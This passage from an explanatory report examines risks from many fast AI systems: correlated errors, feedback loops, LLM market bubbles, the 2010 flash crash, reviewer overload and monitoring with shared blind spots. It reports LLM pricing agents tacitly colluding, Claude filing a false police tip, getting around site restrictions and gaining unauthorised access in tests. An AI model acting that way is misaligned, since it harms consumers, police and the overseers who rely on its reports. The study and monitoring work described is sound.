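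Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sort such failures by the agents' goals. In *miscoordination*, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In *conflict*, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, which can happen even if each does exactly what its owner asked. In *collusion*, agents cooperate where they are supposed to compete. The report also lists seven factors that make failures more likely: private information, network effects (which include correlated failures), selection pressures, destabilising dynamics such as feedback loops, problems of commitment and trust, goals or abilities that emerge only in a group, and new security vulnerabilities. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that they almost entirely neglect the benefits of having many agents, so the report is better as a list of what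 to look for than as a guide to how likely each problem is. Researchers have measured correlated errors, feedback loops and collusion more directly than the other items on the list.

### Why ten opinions can be worth less than two

Suppose n predictors estimate the same number. Each has errors with variance v, and the errors of any two have a correlation of c. The variance of their average adds up n terms of size v and n × (n − 1) terms of size c × v, then divides by n². This simplifies to:

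variance of the average = v × (c + (1 − c) / n)

Adding predictors shrinks the second part of the variance but not the first. If c is 0.6, the variance cannot fall below 0.6v. Averaging two independent predictors lowers it to 0.5v, which is lower than any number of the correlated ones can achieve. The same rule applies to repeated estimates by one model, but here the predictors are different models from different companies, which a buyer might expect to be more independent.

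| Correlation between errors | Worth of 3 predictors | Worth of 10 | Worth of any number, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 10.0 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The last row uses a measured value from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026). Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for people. All three models also overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so averaging their forecasts can't remove that error.

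The correlation of 0.77 probably exaggerates how much the models share mistakes. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two ideal forecasters who both gave a fair coin a 50% chance of heads would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, though neither made a mistake. But bad luck can't explain all of the models' error, because the Metaculus crowd's average squared error was 0.084, about half that of the models.

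In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, which suggests that a firm that buys only the best models will get models with more similar errors.

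Random choice is a low standard, though. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would also agree more often than chance. And if the answer key contains a mistake, good models will agree on the correct answer and be marked wrong.

Someone who polls several models can still lose a lot of accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%, and at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. The vote counted weak and strong models equally, which accounts for some of the loss, but a user who doesn't know the answers can't easily tell which models to leave out.

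### When every employer uses the same software

A rejected applicant can try another firm, but this helps less if the next firm's software makes the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated firms hiring for the same job, each of which interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked people independently at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere (0.75^20). If all 20 used one model that always gave the same ranking, 75% would get none. When each firm picked a model at random from a range of models, about 20% of applicants still got no interview.

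Some of that 20% may have been unsuitable applicants whom 20 careful recruiters working separately would also have turned down, so the figure does not measure harm alone. The simulation shows only that the opinions of different models are far from independent.

Shared software can also lower the quality of the people hired, even when it is more accurate than the recruiters it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this for two firms that hire one person each, in random order. It can happen, for example, in a pool with two strong candidates and many weak ones, if a recruiter ranks a strong candidate first 75% of the time and the software does so 85% of the time, but each ranks a strong candidate second only half the time.

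If both firms use the software, the first to hire gets a strong candidate 85% of the time. The second has to take the next name on the same list, which is a strong candidate 50% of the time, so the average is 67.5%. With separate recruiters, the first firm succeeds 75% of the time and the second about 61%, because it can usually hire its own first choice. The average is then 68%, so both firms would be better off without the software. But neither has a reason to switch back alone, because a firm that returned to its recruiter while its rival kept the software would succeed only 67% of the time.

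The loss in this example is half a percentage point, and it disappears if the software improves a little. At 90% accuracy for first place, two firms sharing it would average 70%. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this problem occurs over some range of accuracies, but not that real software falls within that range. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there, though it doesn't settle the question for other kinds of market. People whom every firm rejects for the same bad reason are probably at greater risk than the firms.

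Speed matters here only indirectly, because a fast, cheap model can screen applicants for thousands of employers, which no single recruiter could do. Software that took a week over each application would still reject the same people.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast that a bank will fail can lead its customers to withdraw their money, and the bank may then fail because of the forecast. Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied what happens when a developer keeps retraining a model on data that the previous version has influenced. The process may reach a *stable point*, a model that fits best the very data it produces. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of later work, gives their condition for this:

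ε < γ / β

Here ε is how far outcomes shift when the model changes, β is how much the training signal changes when the data change, and γ is how steeply the error rises as the model moves away from its best setting. When the condition holds, each round of retraining multiplies the model's distance from the stable point by at most ε × β / γ, which is less than one.

When this condition doesn't hold, the model may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues describe a case where the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half, and 1 if it is lower. A navigation app would face this if all drivers avoided any road it predicted would jam. It forecasts a jam, so everyone stays away and the road is empty. After retraining, it forecasts an empty road, so everyone comes and the road jams. The forecast switches between 1 and 0 forever and is wrong every time.

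The number of systems can decide which of these happens. Suppose a price is $1 above its normal level, and each of several identical systems forecasts that the gap will stay the same. If each forecast moves the next price by 0.1 of the gap it predicts, n systems together produce:

next gap = 0.1 × n × last gap

| Systems | Gap multiplied each round by | Gap after 5 rounds | Gap after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
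| 1 | 0.1 | almost nothing | almost nothing |
| 5 | 0.5 | $0.03 | almost nothing |
| 10 | 1.0 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| 12 | 1.2 | $2.49 | $38 |
| 15 | 1.5 | $7.59 | $3,325 |

A group of five systems settles but a group of twelve diverges, even though each system behaves the same way in both groups. An owner who tested one system alone would find nothing wrong with it. This is the clearest way in which many systems together can create a risk that no single one has.

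The gap grows 38-fold in 20 rounds however long a round lasts, so slowing the systems down would not make them stable. But if they update once a day, someone who checks the price each evening has nearly three weeks to intervene before the gap reaches $38, compared with 20 seconds if they update once a second. A real price would stop rising at some point, because buyers would run out of money or someone would notice that the price was absurd.

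If two of the twelve systems instead forecast an equal gap in the opposite direction, the multiplier falls to 0.1 × (10 − 2), or 0.8, and the price returns to normal. This effect is the main reason to think that diverse systems can steady a market. But it depends on the two systems keeping to their method while the other ten are making money.

### Do language models create bubbles?

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, put language models into a simulated market that economists had earlier tried on people. Six traders forecast the price of an asset for 50 rounds, and earn more the closer they come. The forecasts themselves set the price:

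price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

The 3 is the average dividend and the 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. If every trader forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is what the dividends are worth. Raising one forecast by 1 raises the price by about 0.16, and raising all six by 1 raises it by about 0.95. Because 0.95 is just below 1, the price would drift slowly back to 60 if traders expected the latest price to continue, so a bubble can form only if traders expect a rise to go on.

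Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models in markets where all six traders ran the same model. They defined a bubble as a price that stayed above 300 for at least three rounds. Four models formed a bubble every time, and a fifth did so in 40% of its runs. Three, including Gemini 3 Flash, kept the price at or near 60. The other seven avoided bubbles but often made biased forecasts. People had formed bubbles in five of the six earlier markets, so bubbles can form without AI or unusual speed.

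Mixing the models did not reliably prevent bubbles. When six different models traded together, bubbles formed in about half of 50 runs. Only two of the six formed bubbles when they ran the whole market, so a market run by one of the six chosen at random would have had a bubble about a third of the time.

The calm models had changed their behaviour. When Gemini 3 Flash traded with five copies of Qwen3-14B, which always forms bubbles, it soon stopped forecasting 60 and began predicting the others' forecasts. It earned an average of 536 points a round, compared with 388 for the copies of Qwen, and made the bubbles sharper. In the same position, GPT-5 Mini combined its estimate of the asset's worth with the trend, and later followed the trend alone. It dampened the swings but earned only 320 points. An owner choosing between the two by earnings would therefore have picked the one that made the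 market less stable.

Other experiments are more reassuring. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), models mostly kept prices near the asset's value, whether a market used one model or several, and formed weaker bubbles than people do. Saxena and colleagues suspect that earlier studies tried too narrow a range of models. Market design probably matters too, because their market sets prices directly from forecasts, which gives any shared belief a strong effect.

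Models also seem less likely than people to copy one another. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated classic herding experiments, in which each investor has some private information and can see what others have done. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) reports that the models followed their own information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for people. Hansen and Lee could still get the models to herd by changing the setup.

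Traders can make the same trades at the same time without copying each other. The investors in a herding experiment each have their own information, while competing funds may give the same news to similar models. If the models misread the news in the same way, the funds will all sell at once. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that AI traders act on their stated expectations more directly than people do, which would strengthen the effect of a shared mistake.

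The type of system matters too. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw their money from a fund. Programs that learned by trial and error generally coordinated well but withdrew too much when the fund's assets might default. Language models behaved differently. A bank regulator who knew only that "AI" managed a fund's money could not predict from these studies whether the AI would rush to withdraw it.

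### High prices without an agreement

In other markets, the danger is that the systems collude. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms, one copy per firm, over 300 rounds. They instructed each model to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. Each model received both prices and its own firm's sales, and wrote notes for its next turn, but could not message the other.

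If each product costs $1 to make, the study's demand formula implies that two competing firms would charge about $1.47, while a monopolist who owned both would charge about $1.92. The models charged more than the competitive price under both instructions that the study compared. Profits were close to a monopolist's when the instruction only repeated that profit was the goal. Prices were lower when the instruction included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more. A shop owner could easily write either instruction without thinking about competition.

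Avoiding price wars seems to be part of the reason. When Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the model set higher prices than it had before. The models also tended to answer a rival's price cut with cuts of their own over several rounds, which makes undercutting unlikely to be profitable.

Speed probably makes such prices easier to sustain. By the same demand formula, each firm earns about $34 a round at the monopoly price. A firm that undercuts its rival can earn about $41 until the rival responds, after which both earn about $22 if they return to the competitive price. Undercutting brings a month of extra profit if the rival changes its prices once a month. If the rival responds within a minute, undercutting brings almost no extra profit, so even a firm that cares little about the future will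 keep its price high.

The result held when Fish and colleagues added noise, gave the two firms different kinds of pricing agent, or used GPT-5.2. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found something similar in a game where firms choose how much of several products to sell. The models divided the products between them without being told to and without communicating directly. Most of this evidence comes from games with very few sellers, and high prices should be harder to maintain when any one of many firms can gain customers by cutting its price.

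Fish and colleagues report that several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have already adopted generative AI for pricing, as has Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. They also cite research in which firms that adopted AI pricing raised their markups faster than other firms. The software might have raised markups by estimating demand better, or growing firms might have been more likely to buy it, so the faster increase is not by itself evidence of collusion.

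### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

The best-documented accident among fast systems happened on the afternoon of May 6, 2010, long before language models existed. US share prices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The staff of two regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published their findings on September 30 (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*). The account below follows the summary in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

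Investors were already nervous about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 *E-Mini* contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a bet on the future level of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company's program was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes, compared with more than five hours for an earlier sale of the same size that took price and time into account.

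High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought many of the first contracts. They rarely hold more than a few thousand, so at 2:41 they began to sell. Their trading raised the volume, which made the fund company's program sell faster. The price fell by about 3% in four minutes.

Then the fast traders ran short of other buyers and passed the contracts back and forth among themselves. From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price dropped another 1.7%. Offers to buy were down to $58 million, from nearly $6 billion that morning.

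The selling program formed a feedback loop similar to the one in the worked example. If every contract it sold led to m contracts of trading, each round would multiply the volume by 0.09 × m, so its sales would keep accelerating once m was above 11. In those last seconds, the fast traders exchanged about 135 contracts for each one they kept. Some of that trading was not a response to the program, so 135 is not an estimate of m, but it shows that volume had become a poor measure of how many people wanted to buy.

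At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. This gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders, according to CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner. CME Group later testified that the price steadied when trading resumed, then rose from about 1,056 to 1,097 within three minutes. So the pause broke the loop even though the fund company's program, which had helped to start it, kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising.

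A second crisis hit individual shares. Many firms' trading systems switched off automatically when prices moved past preset limits. Staff then had to work out whether the data were wrong or something terrible had happened. Some firms traded by hand but could not keep up with a nearly tenfold rise in volume, and many withdrew from the market altogether. With so few buyers left, some sell orders were matched with placeholder offers that dealers had never expected anyone to accept. Some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their earlier levels.

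Each firm's decision to stop trading was sensible, but so many firms had similar limits that they stopped together. The exchange's pause halted buyers and sellers at the same time, whereas the firms' separate pauses mostly removed the buyers and left the sell orders in place. Later market rules have tried to address this weakness.

*The Flash Crash*, a set of slides about the day, counts only 16 high-frequency traders among the 15,422 traders in the E-Mini. The fund company's program accounted for 35,000 of the more than 80,000 contracts that long-term investors sold on balance before the pause. US authorities later accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash with orders he never meant to carry out, though how much these mattered is still disputed. On any of these accounts, the fall became so steep because programs reacted to one another faster than other buyers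 could step in.

### What carries over to language models

Language models are far too slow to replace the fast traders. In the last 15 seconds before the pause, those traders exchanged about 1,800 contracts a second. GPT-6 Astra writes about 720 tokens in that time, fewer than OpenAI's sample record lists for the little matrix script. A model could still write or adjust a fast trading program, and it could take part in a slower version of the same loop, such as shops repricing every hour.

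Language models also act in many more places than trading programs do, and most of those places have no exchange that can stop everyone for five seconds. The results are also hard to reverse. The exchanges were able to cancel 20,000 trades by that evening, but if models wrongly rejected job applications at thousands of firms for a month, no institution could find all the rejections, let alone undo them.

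Systems that share a model can also fail together. A faulty update can change the behaviour of all of them on the same day, and an attacker who finds one trick that works can use it on every one. Nagaraj and Lee model this as a common shock. Adding more systems doesn't reduce it, just as it doesn't reduce c in the formula for averages, and adding more of the same kind makes the shared model a more rewarding target. They conclude that monitoring can't replace prevention when harm is irreversible. This follows largely from their assumption that a reviewer can't catch such an action in time. Their numbers are also illustrative, so the work describes how the risk would behave but not how large it is.

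For language models, there is much stronger evidence of the conditions that could lead to harm than of the harm itself. Researchers have measured shared errors on real questions, but they have seen bubbles and high prices only in simulations. The flash crash was real but involved simpler programs. Spiro looked for effects on people by checking whether Metaculus forecasts moved towards the models' answers after ChatGPT came out. He detected no such movement on 179 questions after allowing for the forecasts getting closer to the truth. But a study of that size had only about a one in four chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, and Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled.

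Warnings about a financial crisis are more speculative. In July 2025, two economists at the European Stability Mechanism, which lends to euro countries in financial trouble, wrote that AI-powered investing by the public could increase herd behaviour and reduce market liquidity, according to Paperjam's *How GenAI could trigger the next financial crisis*. The experiments on herding give some reason to expect less herding, at least while the models have different information.

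A calm record is also weaker evidence of future stability for a group of systems than for a single one. In the worked example, a market with nine identical systems always returns to normal after a disturbance, but one with eleven never does. There would be some warning, because disturbances fade more slowly as the number of systems approaches the limit. A price gap takes one round to halve with five systems and about seven rounds with nine.

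## What happens to the people who must check or stop the output?

Language models make it much cheaper to produce a document, a bug report or an action, but someone still has to judge the result. Suppose 120 items arrive at an office each day and its reviewers can clear 100. The backlog grows by 20 a day, even if every item is excellent. An item that arrives after t days waits:

wait in days = 20 × t / 100

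After 50 days the wait is ten days, and after a year it is 73 days. GDPval's graders needed 109 minutes per item. At that rate, reviewing all 120 items in a day would take 27 full-time reviewers.

Delays begin before the reviewers reach their limit, because items arrive unevenly. If items arrive at random and take varying times to review, one after another, queueing theory gives this formula:

average days from arrival to decision = 1 / (capacity per day − arrivals per day)

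If an office can handle 100 items a day, the average delay is a tenth of a working day when 90 items arrive and a full day when 99 arrive. A 10% increase in load could therefore make delays ten times longer in an office that now copes well.

The reviewers could keep up with 120 items by spending a sixth less time on each, but they would probably miss more mistakes. They could also read only some of the items. Suppose an office used to receive 50 items a day, ten of them valuable, and read them all. It now receives 500 a day, 15 of them valuable. If the reviewers read 100 at random, they will find about three valuable items a day instead of ten, even though more are being sent in.

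### Twice as many papers at STOC

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026, apparently, according to its *Explaining the New Policies*. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and STOC's public list has 1,665. Other conferences have grown too. Submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, tripled in a year to 60,000.

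STOC's programme committee has 99 members. If they wrote all the reviews themselves, at three reviews per paper, each member would have to write about 50 reviews, compared with 24 for 800 papers. They have 13 weeks between the deadline and the decisions, so each would have to write almost four reviews a week. Members can ask outside experts for help, but many of those experts are also busy writing or reviewing papers.

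The organisers worry that AI lets people write papers on important problems without understanding the problem or the field. Their new rules limit each author to five submissions, which are public and carry the authors' names. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* also require a 20- to 30-minute talk for every paper. A human author must give the talk and appear in the recording, although AI may help with the slides. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

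The video takes more of the author's time than the reviewer's, whereas an AI-written paper does the reverse. It could also exclude a correct proof by someone who explains it badly. The organisers describe the rules as experiments. Submissions exceeded the range they had expected, but nobody knows how many there would have been without the limit of five.

### Songs that arrive faster than anyone can listen

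The streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all its new music on peak days, according to Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. At three minutes a track, playing them all once would take 4,500 hours, a day's work for more than 560 people. Those listeners would not be effective at filtering out AI music, since 97% of people in a blind test with two AI songs and one real one could not tell the difference.

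Deezer instead uses software that looks for signatures distinguishing synthetic music from recordings by people. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the software identified more than 42 million synthetic tracks, which Deezer kept out of its recommendations. AI tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. Deezer pays no royalties on streams it finds fraudulent.

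The low share of streams doesn't prove that the filter works, since most new tracks by unknown musicians also get few listeners. AI music still reaches people. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that 74% of streaming users think their playlists contain no fully AI-generated music, while Deezer's own data show that 57% of people have some.

Deezer can keep up with the volume because its software only has to detect whether a machine made a track, while conference reviewers have to judge whether a paper is correct and important, whoever or whatever wrote it.

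### Bug reports, first false and then true

The open-source project curl makes data-transfer software that has many billions of installations. It used to pay outsiders for finding security flaws, but stopped on February 1, 2026, after a flood of AI-written reports about flaws that didn't exist. Project leader Daniel Stenberg (2026) gives an example in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* in which the supposedly faulty function did not exist and the reported crash never happened.

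Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that by October false reports had almost disappeared, but the reviewers' work had become harder. curl had received hundreds of reports within a few months, all involving AI, and they were typically accurate. Each report takes hours to days to assess, and the better ones take longer, presumably because nobody can dismiss them at a glance. So curl has the same problem as in the first example, a queue that grows even though the reports are good.

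Models have made part of the assessment easier, because their reports often include a working demonstration of the problem. But models are still bad at judging whether an ordinary bug is also a security flaw, and how serious it is, so curl's developers have to decide. Several people may also run the same tools and report the same flaw. The project has added its own AI code analysers and review bots, but reports have kept coming at the same rate.

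Stenberg quotes an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a business program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take an engineer 1,780 hours and cost $128,000, about 400 times the price of the scan. That doesn't include fixing anything. Contrast Security sells security software, so it has an interest in making this work look expensive. A firm could start with the 1,000 findings that the scan rated as highly severe, but reviewing those would still take 500 hours.

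Google was still receiving mostly bad reports in October. According to Markovic's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026), Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its reward programme for open-source software after invalid AI submissions overwhelmed the reviewers. TechSpot's *Google pauses bug bounties for open source* (2026) describes the pause as temporary.

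The rewards may explain the difference between Google and curl. Suppose an accepted report earns $500. Someone who needs two days to write a report will send it only if the flaw is probably real. Someone who can generate a report for $1 makes a profit on average even if it has only a 1% chance of being accepted, because the expected reward is $5. At that rate, if each report takes three hours to assess, reviewers spend 300 hours for every real flaw. Without a reward, people have less reason to send in a guess. But models also improved between February and the spring, so ending the payments may not be the main reason curl's false reports disappeared.

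People who work alone can fall behind even sooner. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Donald Knuth has temporarily stopped accepting error reports for his books because readers with language models can generate them faster than he can check them.

### When effort stops being a signal

The effort of writing used to limit how much people sent in, and readers could also learn something about the writer from it. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured this on Freelancer.com, where workers apply for one-off coding jobs with a price and a short written proposal. They used a language model to score how well each proposal fitted the job, and click records to estimate how long the worker had spent on it.

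Before language models became common, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored to the job raised a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it took effort, and workers who made the effort were more likely to complete the job.

After language models spread, employers became much less willing to pay for tailored proposals, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a worker would finish the job. When workers used the platform's own AI writing tool, they tended to put less effort into the better-tailored proposals. This fits the economist Michael Spence's 1973 theory that a signal separates strong candidates from weak ones only if it is harder for the weak ones to send. With a language model, anyone can produce a good letter in seconds.

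Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market using data from before language models, then simulated hiring as if employers could learn nothing about workers from their proposals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%, partly because workers had to compete on price. The real effect could be smaller, since employers may still learn something from proposals.

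*Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), another study of cover letters on the platform, found no evidence that overall matching rates or wages had changed over six months. Employers relied less on the letters and more on workers' past jobs on the platform. The results conflict less than they seem, because the simulated hiring rate fell by only 1.5% and the main change was in who got the jobs. But past jobs may be a poor replacement for the letters, since a good programmer who has just joined has none to show. Galdin and Silbert also estimate that a worker's visible characteristics, including reputation on the platform, explain only about 3% of the variation in ability.

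### Harm before anyone notices

A bad document can sit in a queue without hurting anyone, but an agent's action usually takes effect at once. The number of harmful actions before anyone detects the problem is roughly:

harmful actions = number of agents × actions per hour × harmful share × hours until someone notices

If 1,000 agents each take 60 actions an hour, one action in 10,000 is harmful, and there is a 24-hour delay, the result is 1,000 × 60 × 0.0001 × 24 = 144 harmful actions. The table varies one of these numbers at a time.

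| Change | Harmful actions before detection |
|---|---|
| None | 144 |
| Agents work at half the speed | 72 |
| 10,000 agents | 1,440 |
| Someone notices after an hour | 6 |
| Someone notices after 60 days | 8,640 |

The formula treats every harmful action as equally bad, although a single one could matter more than all the others. It also assumes that someone can stop all the agents as soon as the problem is discovered.

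If the delay before someone investigates an alarm stays the same, twice as many agents do twice as much harm. If the people who investigate alarms fall behind, harm grows faster than the number of agents. Suppose 1,000 agents set off 120 alarms a day, and staff can investigate 100. After 30 days, 600 alarms are waiting, and a new one waits six days. With 2,000 agents there are 240 alarms a day, so 4,200 are waiting after 30 days, and a new one waits 42 days. If the harm continues until someone investigates the alarm, it is 14 times as great, because there are twice as many agents and the delay is seven times as long.

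An overloaded queue is therefore another risk that many systems create together and none creates alone. Unlike the price feedback loop, this problem shrinks if the agents slow down. At half the speed, the 1,000 agents would set off 60 alarms a day, and the staff could keep up.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes real cases, though on a much smaller scale. During tests and internal work, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and got around restrictions on other sites. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact.

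One form was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). It had no real information. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the police received the tip on July 18 and that Anthropic took more than two months to discover it. Anthropic told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), 81 days after the tip arrived.

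The false tip doesn't seem to have diverted police resources, but the company took two months to notice it. The delay matters more than the damage in this case, because the company might take as long to notice a thousand false tips. That many would probably attract attention sooner, at least if they all went to the same police force.

### Flaws found faster than people can fix them

When a report of a security flaw is correct, the developers have to fix the flaw and everyone who runs the software has to install the fix. Stenberg lists some of the fixes from spring 2026, including 271 in Firefox, at least 450 at Oracle and 127 in Chrome, up from 30. The flaws existed already, so fixing them should make software safer in the long run. Stenberg also says new findings tend to be less serious, and he expects the pace to slow eventually. Until then, attackers can use AI to find the same flaws.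 Justin Cappos, a security professor at New York University, thinks AI is better at exploiting flaws than at fixing them.

He spoke to Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) for *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, a report on a series of outages in November 2026. Microsoft's email and office services went down on November 11. On November 13, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase had trouble processing payments on November 16, and Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency had outages the next day.

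US officials said there was no sign that the outages were connected or that attackers had caused them. Microsoft blamed a defect in a network fix it began installing in the summer, and said AI was not the cause. Only the NSA's outage has a reported link to AI. The agency said its network had failed during routine maintenance, but Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the cause was patching after an October alert about flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. AI had helped to find those flaws.

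So the outages are weak evidence that AI is making computer systems less reliable. But pressure to install fixes quickly could make outages more frequent, even if each has a separate cause. Suppose an organisation installs 50 fixes a month and one in 1,000 causes an outage. It will have an outage about every 20 months. If it has to install 200 a month, and the rush makes each one twice as likely to cause an outage, it will have one about every two and a half months. Testing the fixes for longer before installing them would prevent some of these outages, but would also leave the flaws open to attack for longer.

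### Can models do the checking?

Models that produce work this quickly can also review it quickly, and the number of reviewing models can grow with the workload. This is already happening where the check has a definite answer, as with computer-checked proofs and Deezer's music filter. Models can also do a first round of reading for people. STOC offered authors an optional automated review for its 2026 conference, and AISTATS plans to release an AI review alongside the human ones for its 2027 conference, according to its *Call for Papers*. STOC lets its 2027 reviewers use language models to support their own judgement but not to replace it.

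For agents, an automatic check can almost eliminate the delay before someone notices a problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

Such a check has to raise very few false alarms. The 1,000 agents in the example take 1.44 million actions a day. If a checker catches 90% of the harmful actions but flags one in 1,000 of the others, it raises about 130 true alarms and 1,440 false ones a day. Staff who can investigate 100 alarms a day would be worse off than before. Blocking every flagged action would prevent most of the harm without waiting for the staff, but it would interrupt about 1,440 legitimate tasks a day.

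Correlated errors limit how much checking can achieve. Suppose each check misses 10% of the harmful actions. If the checks make independent mistakes, a few of them together catch nearly all of the harmful actions. In the last column of the table, a fifth of the harmful actions instead look harmless to every copy of the model, and the checks make independent mistakes only on the rest.

| Number of checks | Missed per day, independent mistakes | Missed per day, with a shared blind spot |
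|---|---|---|
| 0 | 144 | 144 |
| 1 | 14 | 40 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 30 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 29 |

The first check is worth having in both cases. With a shared blind spot, however, no number of further checks can reduce the misses below about 29 a day. A different company's model may share fewer of the agents' mistakes, but models from different companies still share some. A further check can also add little if the sender has already used the same model. An author who revises a paper until a model finds no more mistakes has improved the paper, but a reviewer who then asks the same model will probably learn nothing new.

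Anthropic has used models to check far more material than people could read. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The first automated search, of about 141,000 transcripts, led Anthropic to three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The fourth incident happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August.

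Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. People would have needed about 900 working years to review them at ten minutes each. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. This is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test of the search. A search that missed half of such incidents would still have a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four, if each miss were independent. All four occurred in tests from the same outside partner, so the search could be worse at finding incidents of a different kind.

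People could look for a model's blind spots by reading a random sample of the actions it approved, but this works poorly when harm is rare. After three checks in the example, about one in 50,000 of the remaining actions is harmful. Staff who read 100 of them a day would find a harmful one about every 500 days.

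## Which limits on speed and volume work, and what do they cost?

If people can't check or stop the output of fast systems in time, they can instead limit what the systems do. Stock markets have tried this the longest, and regulators added several new limits after the flash crash of May 2010.

### Pausing a market

During the crash, each firm decided on its own when to stop trading, which removed buyers but left sellers. Since 2013, US exchanges have instead all paused trading in a share at the same time. Under the LULD Plan ("limit up, limit down"), most large companies' shares can trade only within 5% of their average price over the previous five minutes. A share that has averaged $25 can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. If orders stay at the edge of this band for 15 seconds, every exchange stops trading the share for at least five minutes.

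The SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) made the bands permanent. When a share's price reached the edge of its band, it moved away within five seconds more than 90% of the time, and exchanges had to cancel fewer mispriced trades than before. The order also narrowed the bands for the first 15 minutes of the day. That should prevent more mispriced trades, but the exchanges' analysis suggested it could quadruple interruptions if traders didn't adapt.

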